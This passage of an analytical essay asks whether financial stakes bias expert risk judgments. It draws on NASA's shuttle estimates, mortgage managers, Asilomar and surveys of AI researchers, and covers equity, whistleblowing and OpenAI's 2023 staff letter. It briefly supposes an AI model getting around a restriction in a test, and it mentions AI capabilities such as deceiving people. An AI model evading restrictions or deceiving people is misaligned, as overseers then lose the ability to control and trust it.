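| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers put the risk of engine failure about 33 times lower than NASA's own engineers did, so the usual account, that engineers knew better than their managers, cannot fully explain the differences. The estimates became more reassuring as the stake in the engine's reputation grew, and the independent consultant's was the least reassuring. This ordering is suggestive at most, because the estimates came largely from interviews with a few people.

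The shuttle failed twice in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was therefore about right, and the managers' figure was too low by a factor of more than 1,000. A shuttle with a 1 percent chance of failure on each flight would complete 24 flights without a loss 79 percent of the time, so the 24 successful flights before Challenger's last were little reason to prefer the managers' figure.

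The failure record of solid-fuel rockets was better evidence than the count of successful flights. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 such rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that even very careful work could not get the rate down to 1 in 1,000. NASA replied that those rockets carried no people, and that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether NASA meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

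NASA also had warnings from earlier shuttle flights. On several of them, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the designers had expected no damage. According to Feynman (1987), NASA came to believe that if the seals leaked and the flight succeeded, the leak could not be serious. On one flight the gas had eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge has no safety margin, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

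Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence and did not choose between them. They may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep paying, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they were so out of touch with their engineers. The argument about the seals suggests they were sincere, because officials made it to one another when deciding whether to fly, and Feynman thought they had fooled themselves. But a manager who privately believed the risk was 1 percent might still have launched and hoped for the best. It seems most likely that the managers' interests influenced what they believed, and that they also exaggerated their confidence somewhat to the government. NASA may also have promoted optimists, but Feynman did not look into that.

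At least one group at NASA kept its standards high despite its stake in the shuttle's success. The people who checked the shuttle's software worked under the same budget and schedule as the rest of the program, and Feynman thought their work was of the highest quality. A separate team tested each new program as a hostile customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious.

### Mortgage managers who bought houses

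Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers believed what they said, partly because none of them had to stake anything of their own on the figure. Wall Street offers a better test. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, a business known as securitization. Many people later assumed that the bankers had seen the crash coming and kept selling anyway. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at what the bankers did with their own homes.

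They took 400 midlevel managers, such as vice presidents and traders, from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in early 2006, and traced their home purchases and sales through public records. As comparison groups, they also traced 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also received large bonuses, while the lawyers resembled the managers in age and location. If the managers foresaw a crash, they should have sold houses before it, or at least avoided buying more.

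In 2005, close to the peak of the housing market, the securitization managers bought about 12 second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The difference from the analysts remained after adjusting for age and for owning several homes, but the difference from the lawyers could have been chance. The managers also sold fewer homes that year than either group. Over the whole decade, their housing investments did worse than those of both groups, and managers at firms that fared badly in the crisis did particularly poorly.

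The managers who bought second homes seem to have been sincerely mistaken about the housing market. The purchases did nothing for their employers, and the managers stood to lose their own money if prices fell. Strategic speech therefore doesn't explain their views of the market well, though it does explain the tobacco companies' conduct.

Large bonuses alone do not seem to explain why the managers bought houses during the boom. Their average income, as stated on their mortgage applications, rose by about 37 percent between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16 percent for the analysts. A manager with a large bonus might have bought a summer house despite expecting a crash. But if he expected the crash in his own industry, he would also have expected the bonuses to stop, and would have bought a cheaper house relative to his income. Cheng and colleagues found little sign of that. The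 managers were also quicker than the other groups to sell homes they had bought during the boom once the bust came, which suggests that they had counted on incomes that did not last.

Several things limit how far one can generalize from this test. It concerns a general fall in house prices, and the managers were not risky borrowers themselves. They could have known that the loans they packaged were bad, as some bankers' emails suggest, without expecting those loans to bring down the whole market. Some may have hedged by betting against housing stocks, which property records would not show. A minority may also have seen the crash coming without noticeably changing the average.

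The study also doesn't show that the managers' jobs biased them. A reasonable person with all the evidence might have missed the bubble too, although that wouldn't explain why the managers bought homes more eagerly than the analysts. If the managers' beliefs were distorted, the cause could be their work or the way firms chose whom to hire. In a column about their findings, Cheng, Raina and Xiong suggested groupthink as a possible cause, but also noted that firms may prefer to hire people prone to optimism because they are cheaper to motivate.

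### Biologists who halted their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them warned of its risks, even though the discoveries and credit it promised gave them an incentive to call it safe. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey tumor virus into a common gut bacterium, after other scientists objected. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, including any that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. Two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed a key part of the technique.

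Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous.

Asilomar shows that experts can warn about a technology on which their careers depend, but these experts had less to lose by warning than it might seem, and some of their own interests favored caution. The pause applied to everyone, so those who observed it would not lose discoveries to rivals who had also stopped. Laboratory workers would probably have been the first to fall ill from an escaped microbe. Lawyers at the meeting told the scientists that they could be liable for accidents. Many participants also feared that legislators would impose harsher rules if scientists did not make their own.

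There was also little money in the field yet. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in 1976. By the following year many biologists were lobbying against proposed US laws on recombinant DNA, and James Watson came to regret signing the letter. The biologists had more to lose by then, but they also had better evidence, because experiments had found the weakened laboratory bacteria less dangerous than people had feared. The US government relaxed its rules from the late 1970s onward, and no epidemic followed. The biologists' original estimates of the risk appear to have been too high, though one would expect people protecting their careers to underestimate it.

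### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed that the people who build a technology can have more doubts about it than its other supporters. *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 book on the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, groups people by how close they are to the work that produces knowledge about the technology. Those who design and test a guidance system know how many assumptions go into a figure for its accuracy, so they treat it with some caution. Officials and managers who are committed to the missile program but get the figure from others tend to trust it. People who are alienated from the program, or who favor a rival weapon such as the bomber, doubt it most. A graph of uncertainty against distance therefore dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

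NASA fits this description if its managers are in the trough and its engineers on the near side. A small study of the British chemical industry fits it too. Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, questioned 19 senior managers of a major chemical company and found that they saw lower risks than British toxicologists did. But the managers probably had a larger stake in their company's success than the average toxicologist did. Their distance from the laboratory and their stake could each explain their confidence, and comparing managers with scientists cannot separate the two.

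Other cases fit MacKenzie's curve badly. Rocketdyne's engineers were as close to the shuttle's engines as anyone, yet they were far more confident than NASA's engineers. Many of the securitization managers worked on forecasting and pricing mortgage securities, but their expertise did not make them cautious about housing. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied American climate modelers in the 1990s, argued that people who build models can become too attached to them to see their faults, and that scientists who work with observations are often more critical. MacKenzie sketched his curve rather than plotting it from measurements, and it is easy to decide after the fact who belongs in the trough.

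The idea is still useful for deciding whom to ask. An AI company's sales staff and investors are committed to its models but know the test results mostly from summaries, so their confidence is weaker evidence than the confidence of the people who ran the tests. A fair test of the trough would compare employees who own similar amounts of equity but differ in how directly they work with the evidence.

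### How AI compares with these cases

The personal stakes are much larger in AI. The securitization managers who bought homes during the boom reported an average annual income of about $339,000, which is probably an understatement. The mean holding of an Anthropic employee at the IPO price is $44 million, about 130 times that income. Most toxicologists and NASA managers had little more than a salary, a budget and a reputation to protect.

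Larger financial stakes do not necessarily make judgments of AI risk more distorted. The thousandfold disagreement at NASA arose among people who would not get rich from a successful launch. In tobacco research, the gap was extreme because companies chose the authors and suppressed results, and there is no sign that those authors became unusually rich. Across these cases, the size of the gap seems to depend less on what each expert stood to earn than on who controlled the evidence and how easily others could check it.

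AI resembles some of these cases more than others in how much feedback experts get on their judgments. Other researchers can repeat a drug trial, and house prices began to fall within about two years of the 2006 conference. AI developers learn about everyday failures at least as quickly, because users complain. They get less feedback on catastrophic failures than NASA, which had lost one shuttle by its 25th flight. They may see near misses, as NASA did, but near misses can be read in two ways. If a model gets around a restriction in a test and no harm follows, its developer can treat this as a warning or, like the officials who approved the seals, as proof that such behavior is tolerable.

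Chemical safety may be the closest match to AI, since toxicologists rarely learn whether a substance they approved has given anyone cancer. Surveys in the field from 1988 to 2025 have found that industry scientists and other scientists judge risks differently, although the surveys asked different questions. Such differences can apparently last a whole career when experts seldom learn whether they were right.

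Sincerity will also be harder to test in AI. The bankers' houses showed what they expected of the market, but an employee's decision to keep her AI shares shows almost nothing about how likely she thinks human extinction is, because no other investment would pay off then either. It shows more about how likely she thinks lesser disasters are, such as an accident that she would survive but that would ruin her company.

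AI probably compares worst with these other technologies in its supply of independent experts. In the British survey, 37 percent of the toxicologists worked mainly in industry, while 43 percent were in universities or government. Anyone could buy cigarettes and study the smoke, and most of the reviews that Barnes and Bero examined came from authors without industry ties. Outside researchers can usually study only the AI models that companies have released. The biologists at Asilomar worked mostly in universities with public money, and Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that this mattered. He thought scientists and the public should agree early on rules for a new technology, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. In AI, companies already build the most capable models.

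A shortage of independent experts also makes bias harder to detect. Slovic and colleagues could see that industry toxicologists gave unusual answers only because they could compare them with academics and government scientists. If nearly everyone who knows the strongest AI models well works for a company that makes them, those experts could share a bias, and a survey would show only that they agree.

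## Do AI researchers' views of risk vary with their employer?

A few of the surveys on AI researchers' views of risk compare answers by employer. Researchers in companies and universities gave similar answers to most questions, while people who specialize in AI safety were much more worried than either group. But very few respondents worked at frontier AI companies, so the results are weak evidence about the views of the people with the most at stake.

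### Companies and universities

The largest comparison is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which uses 4,260 responses collected in the summer of 2024 from people who had recently posted research papers on AI. About 77 percent worked in universities or research organizations, and the rest in companies or the public sector.

Researchers in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as one would expect if a stake in AI leads people to play down its dangers. But similar shares in every sector thought that most people do not understand the potential risks, and that computer scientists understand them best. Industry researchers and academics also differed little on whether AI companies should need explicit permission to train their models on someone's text or images, a question with a lot of money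 at stake for the industry. Among industry researchers, 43 percent said yes, compared with 47 percent of academics, and the difference was not statistically significant.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked what worried each researcher most about AI. Seven percent of those in companies named hype, compared with 4 percent of the others. We would expect a financial stake to make company researchers less worried about hype, since hype raises the value of AI companies. But a researcher who thinks people exaggerate what AI can do may also think they exaggerate its dangers, which would explain why company researchers find the public too worried. Jobs were the main worry of 9 percent in companies and 7 percent elsewhere, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Almost nobody in a company named environmental harm, compared with 2 percent in universities. That difference is consistent with the influence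 of a financial stake, because AI companies run the data centers that use so much electricity, but few people in either group named environmental harm as their main worry.

Researchers' expectations of the technology mattered more than where they worked. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Hype was the main worry of 2 percent of those who thought AGI was inevitable and 10 percent of those who did not. Only 3 percent of all respondents named existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad, and the paper does not break that figure down by employer.

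Researchers outside that 3 percent may still think extinction is possible. In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024)). A researcher could give that answer and still name misinformation as her main worry, because misinformation is already happening.

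People who design surveys can also have a stake in the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and they object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they could foresee the future. They argue that public debate gives extreme risks too much attention. Each team chose a question whose answer supports its outlook, though both answers may be accurate.

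### Could the gap be chance?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked about catastrophe more directly. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe.) Field asked 111 AI experts, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, how much they agreed with nine statements. The table gives the mean answers to six of them, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

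| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
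| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

On the first statement, people in industry scored 0.30 higher than academics, which looks like the affiliation bias that Slovic and his colleagues found among toxicologists. Whether it could be chance depends on how many people were in each group. Field's percentages and means fit about 55 academics, 14 people in industry and 7 safety researchers, since not everyone finished the survey. Answers to this statement had a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, of 1.19 points. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far apart two groups of this size would typically be by chance, is therefore

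1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/55) ≈ 0.36

The gap of 0.30 is smaller than its standard error. If academics and people in industry held identical views on average, samples of this size would still differ by at least 0.30 about 40 percent of the time. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 points in the opposite direction to 1 point in this direction. Field's data therefore don't establish an affiliation bias, but they don't rule out a large one either. A survey would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of 0.30.

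The other statements don't show a consistent pattern either. People in industry were less worried than academics on the first three statements in the table and more worried on the last three. They were the least likely of the three groups to say that safety work wastes time. All six of these gaps between industry and academia could be due to chance.

Field's categories also mix employers with roles. Respondents chose the description that best fitted their current work, and the options included "industry engineer or researcher" and "AI safety researcher or professional". Someone who tests models for dangerous behavior at an AI company could have chosen either. If most such people chose safety, the industry group lost its most worried members, and company staff look less worried than they are. The industry group could also include an engineer at a bank or a hospital with no stake in any frontier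 AI company.

### Why safety researchers are more worried

Safety researchers scored 1.70 points lower than academics on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. The standard error of this gap is

1.19 × √(1/7 + 1/55) ≈ 0.48

so the gap is about three and a half times its standard error. Chance would almost never produce that in a random sample. But Field found most of the safety researchers through ERA, a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that also funded the survey and in which Field took part. People from one fellowship may have read the same papers and talked to one another, so seven of them provide less information than seven safety researchers chosen at random.

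Even a perfect sample would not show that safety work made these people worried, because someone who thinks catastrophic risk is overstated is unlikely to apply for a fellowship to reduce it. This selection could produce the whole gap, but the fellows' own stake in the danger being real could also contribute. Field's paper does not report what the fellows believed before they applied, so it cannot separate the two effects.

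Field suggests that many skeptics don't know the arguments. About 63 percent of respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Safety researchers may also account for much of the correlation, because they know the vocabulary and are worried. And people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so their worry may have come first.

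In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Their opinions moved only slightly toward concern, and the differences between the texts could have been due to chance. This suggests that hearing the basic case for concern would not by itself bring skeptics into agreement with safety researchers. But it doesn't show that arguments have no effect, because a safety researcher reads much more in a year than one short passage.

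Selection is even more obvious among leading figures in work on existential risk. In February 2026, organizers of a meeting for them asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the lowest was 5 percent, which was the median among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey.

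The fivefold difference between those medians does not measure bias in either group. The leaders were at the meeting because they already considered these risks serious enough to work on. They also answered more than two years after the researchers, when AI had advanced a great deal. Their question covered disasters from any cause, while the researchers' question covered only AI. Some leaders noted that disempowerment might not be bad if the AI systems in charge kept human values, so the leaders may not all have been estimating the same thing.

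### Forecasts of progress and of catastrophe

Ordinary surveys don't reward people for candor. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to do so by questioning a panel of experts about once a month and offering prizes for accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three rounds, with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

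Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of professions on many forecasts of AI progress, such as how well AI would do on difficult mathematics problems by 2030. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, whereas about 20 would have been significant by chance if the professions agreed perfectly. The excess is hard to interpret because the same people answered related questions, and one unusual group could produce several significant results. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference, which counts against the popular idea that AI company employees expect much faster progress than other experts. But they acknowledge that the groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed real differences.

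These forecasts are about how fast AI will advance, not how dangerous it will be, but the panel's later answers show that the two are closely linked. In May and June 2026, panelists estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year span. The median expert put it at 10 percent if AI advances rapidly by 2030 and 2 percent if it advances slowly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). That summary does not compare the professions.

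A stake in an AI company can also bias an employee's risk estimate in two directions at once, because the estimate depends partly on how fast she expects AI to progress. If she wants her company to succeed, she may expect rapid progress, which raises her estimate. If she wants its models to be safe, she may underestimate the danger at any given speed. Suppose an outsider accepts the panel's medians (10 percent if progress is rapid, 2 percent if it is slow) and, leaving aside intermediate speeds, thinks there is a 20 percent chance of rapid progress. His overall estimate is 3.6 percent (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2). The employee thinks there is a 70 percent chance of rapid progress but halves both risks, so her overall estimate is 3.8 percent (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1). A survey of overall estimates alone would show almost no difference between them, although she thinks AI is half as dangerous as he does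 at either speed. The institute asks about each speed separately, so its survey would reveal the disagreement if it also published the answers by employer.

The panel includes a useful comparison group in superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events and no special tie to AI. Their median probability that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage was 70 percent. The median expert gave 62 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. So experts as a whole did not play down this danger much compared with superforecasters, and they rated it far more likely than the public did. But most of these experts do not work for AI companies, so their median cannot show how company staff see the danger.

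The prizes are also less useful for questions about catastrophe. The institute can check a forecast about a test score within a few years, but it won't be able to reward a correct prediction that most of humanity would die. An employee who wanted to protect her company's reputation would therefore lose little by giving a low figure. Forecasts of progress are a better test of whether company staff know more than other experts. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the groups' accuracy as results come in. If people in industry are more accurate about progress, that would suggest some of their disagreement with outsiders comes from knowledge rather than bias.

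### The missing frontier employees

Only 20 of the 76 industry members of the panel worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The rest worked for other AI companies or had other jobs in the industry. A comparison of these 76 people with 76 others could therefore easily miss even a large effect of working at a leading company. If a job at one of those five lowered a person's estimate of some risk by 8 percentage points, and a job elsewhere in the industry had no effect, the industry group's average would fall by only about 2 points.

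Employees of leading AI developers were also roughly 40 percent as likely as other invitees to join the panel. They made up 18 percent of the people invited in the initial sample but only 8 percent of those who responded. This count uses a broader list of leading developers than the five companies. Murphy and colleagues corrected for the low response rate by giving the employees who did respond about twice as much weight.

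Weighting works if the employees who responded resemble the colleagues who ignored the invitation. Suppose half the staff of a company put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and the other half put it at 2 percent, so the average is 11 percent. If the worried half are four times as likely to respond, the average among respondents will be about 16 percent, and giving each respondent double weight won't change it. The bias could just as well go the other way if worried employees fear that their answers will become known.

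Murphy and colleagues were able to check for one such bias. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has devoted much attention to AI risk, made up 14 percent of those invited and 28 percent of respondents. Giving their answers less weight made no meaningful difference to the overall results. That is reassuring about forecasts of AI progress, but ties to effective altruism could matter more for forecasts of catastrophe.

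Frontier employees were even scarcer in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Of its 272 experts, 227 said what kind of organization they worked for. Nine worked for a frontier AI company and 102 for universities. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, including dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people or designing weapons. On average, they thought there was a 21.5 percent chance that such capabilities would do catastrophic harm within five years, for example by killing more than a million people or costing more than $100 billion.

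The nine frontier employees could hardly have changed that average. If all 227 experts had rated the risk, and each of the nine had given an estimate 20 points below everyone else's, the average would have been 0.8 points lower. But the experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so fewer than nine frontier employees may have rated any particular risk. The panel also judged that developers of general-purpose AI were among those most responsible for dealing with these risks. Almost everyone on the panel worked elsewhere, though their judgment may well be right.

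The study's method would also tend to hide differences between employers. Saeri and colleagues used a Delphi process, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. An employee who began with an unusually low estimate would see that most of the panel disagreed, and might raise it in a later round. This helps a group reach a considered judgment, but the first-round answers are better for detecting an effect of employer. The data are public, so a researcher could check for one, although nine people are too few to reveal any but a very large difference.

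### Equity and changes of employer

None of these surveys breaks down answers by how much equity respondents hold. Employer is a poor substitute, because early employees may hold many times as much as recent hires. Comparing employees with professors is also flawed, since a professor may own shares in a technology company, advise one or hope to work for one. It would be better to compare people who do the same job at the same company but have very different holdings, since they would see similar internal evidence. The survey would also have to compare people who joined at about the same time, because early employees joined when the company was smaller and more focused on its mission.

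A survey could ask respondents for the value of their equity in broad bands, such as under $1 million or over $50 million, and ask what share has vested and whether they can sell it. But anonymity would be hard to protect, because at a company with a few hundred safety staff, a job title, starting year and equity band might identify someone. An employee who suspected this would have a reason to give the answer her employer prefers.

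These surveys also don't report how people's views changed when they joined or left an AI company. Following the same people over time is feasible, however. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which researchers who had made forecasts in 2016 made new ones. Their predictions of when AI would match humans had hardly changed. If the survey had also recorded who had moved between universities and companies, it could have shown whether those people's views had changed more than other respondents' views.

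The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is better placed to do this because it questions people often. Of its 339 original experts, 263 worked outside industry. If 5 percent of them joined an AI company each year, the institute could study about 13 new AI company employees a year, and nearly 40 after three years. That is almost three times as many as Field's whole industry group, and each person's earlier answers would show what they believed before taking the job. The institute would need to update its record of each panelist's employer, ask about equity, and keep people on the panel after they moved. Employees of leading developers were less willing to join the panel, so some panelists might leave after moving to an AI company, when their answers would be most useful.

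Panelists who kept their old jobs would show how much views change without a change of employer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how panelists rated AI's likely importance by 2040, in summer 2025 and again about nine months later, on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. If an expert joined an AI company between the two rounds and raised her rating by 0.2, her rating would have changed no more than the average expert's.

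## Does equity change what AI employees say and do?

Surveys of AI experts don't record how much equity each person holds, so most of the evidence about its effect comes from what employees have said and done in public. Equity could discourage a worried engineer from speaking even if nobody wants to silence her. If her criticism lowers the share price, her own shares lose value, and if she resigns in protest, she forfeits any equity that has not vested. Some contracts have also let a company deliberately discourage criticism by threatening shares that an employee already owned.

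### Stock options and silence about fraud

The best general evidence comes from accounting scandals. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studied 663 companies that shareholders sued over false financial reports. During the misreporting, these companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49 percent of their shares, compared with 1.62 percent at a control group. They also granted more than they did in other years. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, so employees with options gain from it as long as nobody exposes it.

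Among the accused companies, those that avoided a whistleblower had granted options on 2.44 percent of their shares, compared with 1.37 percent at those that had one. Call and colleagues concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a financial reason to keep quiet. However, the size of the effect depends on the comparison. Fortune (2017) reported that the accused companies issued 14 percent more options while they were allegedly misreporting, a much smaller difference than the one between them and the control group.

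In a published discussion of the paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects, and said it did not rule out other explanations. One possibility is that young, fast-growing companies both grant many options and misreport more often. Another is that employees who believe in their company welcome options and are slow to suspect fraud. Granting options to a whole workforce is also an expensive way to silence the few people who know about a false entry.

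In *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) found that companies did more to manage their reported earnings when they gave ordinary employees more options, mainly by changing business activities rather than accounting entries. The link was weaker where outsiders monitored the company more closely. Two innocent explanations, a shortage of cash and an overvalued share price, did not explain the link, though they could still explain the silence that Call and colleagues inferred.

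Experiments can isolate the effect of equity, and their results depend on more than how many shares people hold. In *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018), managers with restricted stock were more willing to report wrongdoing than managers with unrestricted stock if a large reward was available, but could be less willing without one.

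In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a working paper, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 participants to imagine holding stock options. They varied whether the options would vest soon or much later, and whether they were currently worth anything. When the options would vest soon, participants were more willing to report fraud if the options had value than if they were worthless. When vesting was far off, participants were more willing if the options were worthless. One explanation is that people with valuable options want to stop a fraud before it ruins the company. Another is that they plan to sell first. Half of the participants who held stock options in real life said they would sell their stock if they discovered fraud and had the chance, which would be illegal.

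Hypothetical choices are a weak guide to what people do when their jobs are at risk. But the motive to sell shares before speaking up is relevant to AI companies, whose employees often can't sell quickly. For example, an Anthropic engineer who has to wait 60 days after making a trading plan can't easily sell before she speaks up.

All these studies are also limited because they concern fraud, which can be easier to recognize than AI risk. A bookkeeper who notices invented revenue knows that she has something to report, whereas an engineer may persuade herself that an ambiguous test result isn't worth reporting. Equity could therefore affect what the engineer believes before it affects what she says, and a count of whistleblowers can't separate the two effects.

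### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

The largest collective action by AI employees took place while many of them were waiting to sell shares. On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman as chief executive without clearly explaining why. By late Monday morning, more than 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned (Shontell, 2023, *The OpenAI saga is far from over*). By that evening, more than 700 of about 770 had signed (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*). Microsoft had offered them jobs. Within days, Altman returned and most of the directors who had fired him left.

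The employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and Shontell judged it "as good as dead" without Altman. She also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. Some investors were considering writing down their OpenAI shares to zero, apparently to pressure the board, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

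The signatories gave a different reason in the letter. They said they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", Vance, Ludlow and Savov reported in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*. An employee with no shares could have felt the same about a board that removed a popular leader and would not say why.

Later interviews suggest that money mattered to at least some of them. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarizes Business Insider's interviews with current and former staff, who described the threat to join Microsoft as a bluff. Microsoft had promised to match their pay, but the promise was not binding, and one employee doubted that it would replace their lost equity. Another said that Altman was not the best chief executive, but millions of dollars were at stake. Some had felt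 pressure to sign.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, treats the episode as a failure of OpenAI's design. The company had limited the power of outside shareholders so that its board could put safety ahead of profit. But it paid its employees in equity, and they could cripple the company by leaving. The chapter calls these employees "superstakeholders" because they combine a shareholder's interest in profit with power that few shareholders have. The share sale went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so shares worth $1 million at the old valuation would have sold for roughly $2.8 million. The chapter acknowledges that any explanation of the employees' motives is speculative.

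Their motives are harder to work out because more than 90 percent signed, so people with large and small holdings must have behaved almost identically. If only 60 percent had signed, we could check whether those with the most shares to sell were the most likely to sign. New hires had little to sell in December, though they still had unvested shares to protect. They may also have signed out of loyalty, or because they did not want to be among the few who had refused if Altman came back.

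The letter is weak evidence of how dangerous the employees thought AI was, because someone could be very worried and still think the board had handled the firing badly. It is better evidence of their conduct, since nearly all of them chose the leader on whom their shares depended over the board that was supposed to restrain the company.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

OpenAI also used equity to discourage criticism by former employees. It asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on its governance team, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage in May, the company backed down, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Altman said that OpenAI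 had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

OpenAI's threat to former employees' shares could have discouraged criticism even if the company never carried it out. Someone who signed and kept quiet would have left no trace, so nobody outside the company can count the criticisms that the agreements prevented. Such a clause can also deter a former employee who doesn't expect her criticism to lower the share price, because she could still lose all her shares.

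Kokotajlo became more alarmed about AI while he worked at OpenAI and his stake in the company grew. Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, reports that before joining he had not expected AI to match human thinking until 2050. By 2024 he saw an even chance of it by 2027, and he put the chance that such AI would destroy humanity at 70 percent. His case counts against any simple rule that equity makes people optimistic, although he might have been even more alarmed without the equity.

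His estimates also made the sacrifice easier to justify. Two million dollars is worth less to someone who doubts he will have many years to spend it. If people with the highest estimates of risk are the most willing to give up equity, those who give it up to speak will be sincere, but more alarmed than colleagues with the same information.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It complained that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. It asked AI companies to

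- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators
- allow open criticism that protects trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail

Seven of the signatories had left OpenAI, four still worked there, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, while most of the former ones gave their names. OpenAI had just backed down over vested equity in Kokotajlo's case, but current staff could also lose unvested shares, promotions and their jobs.

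Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left amid concern that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI said it had broadened the team's work. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that a company that releases AI must take responsibility for the outcomes and not only study them.

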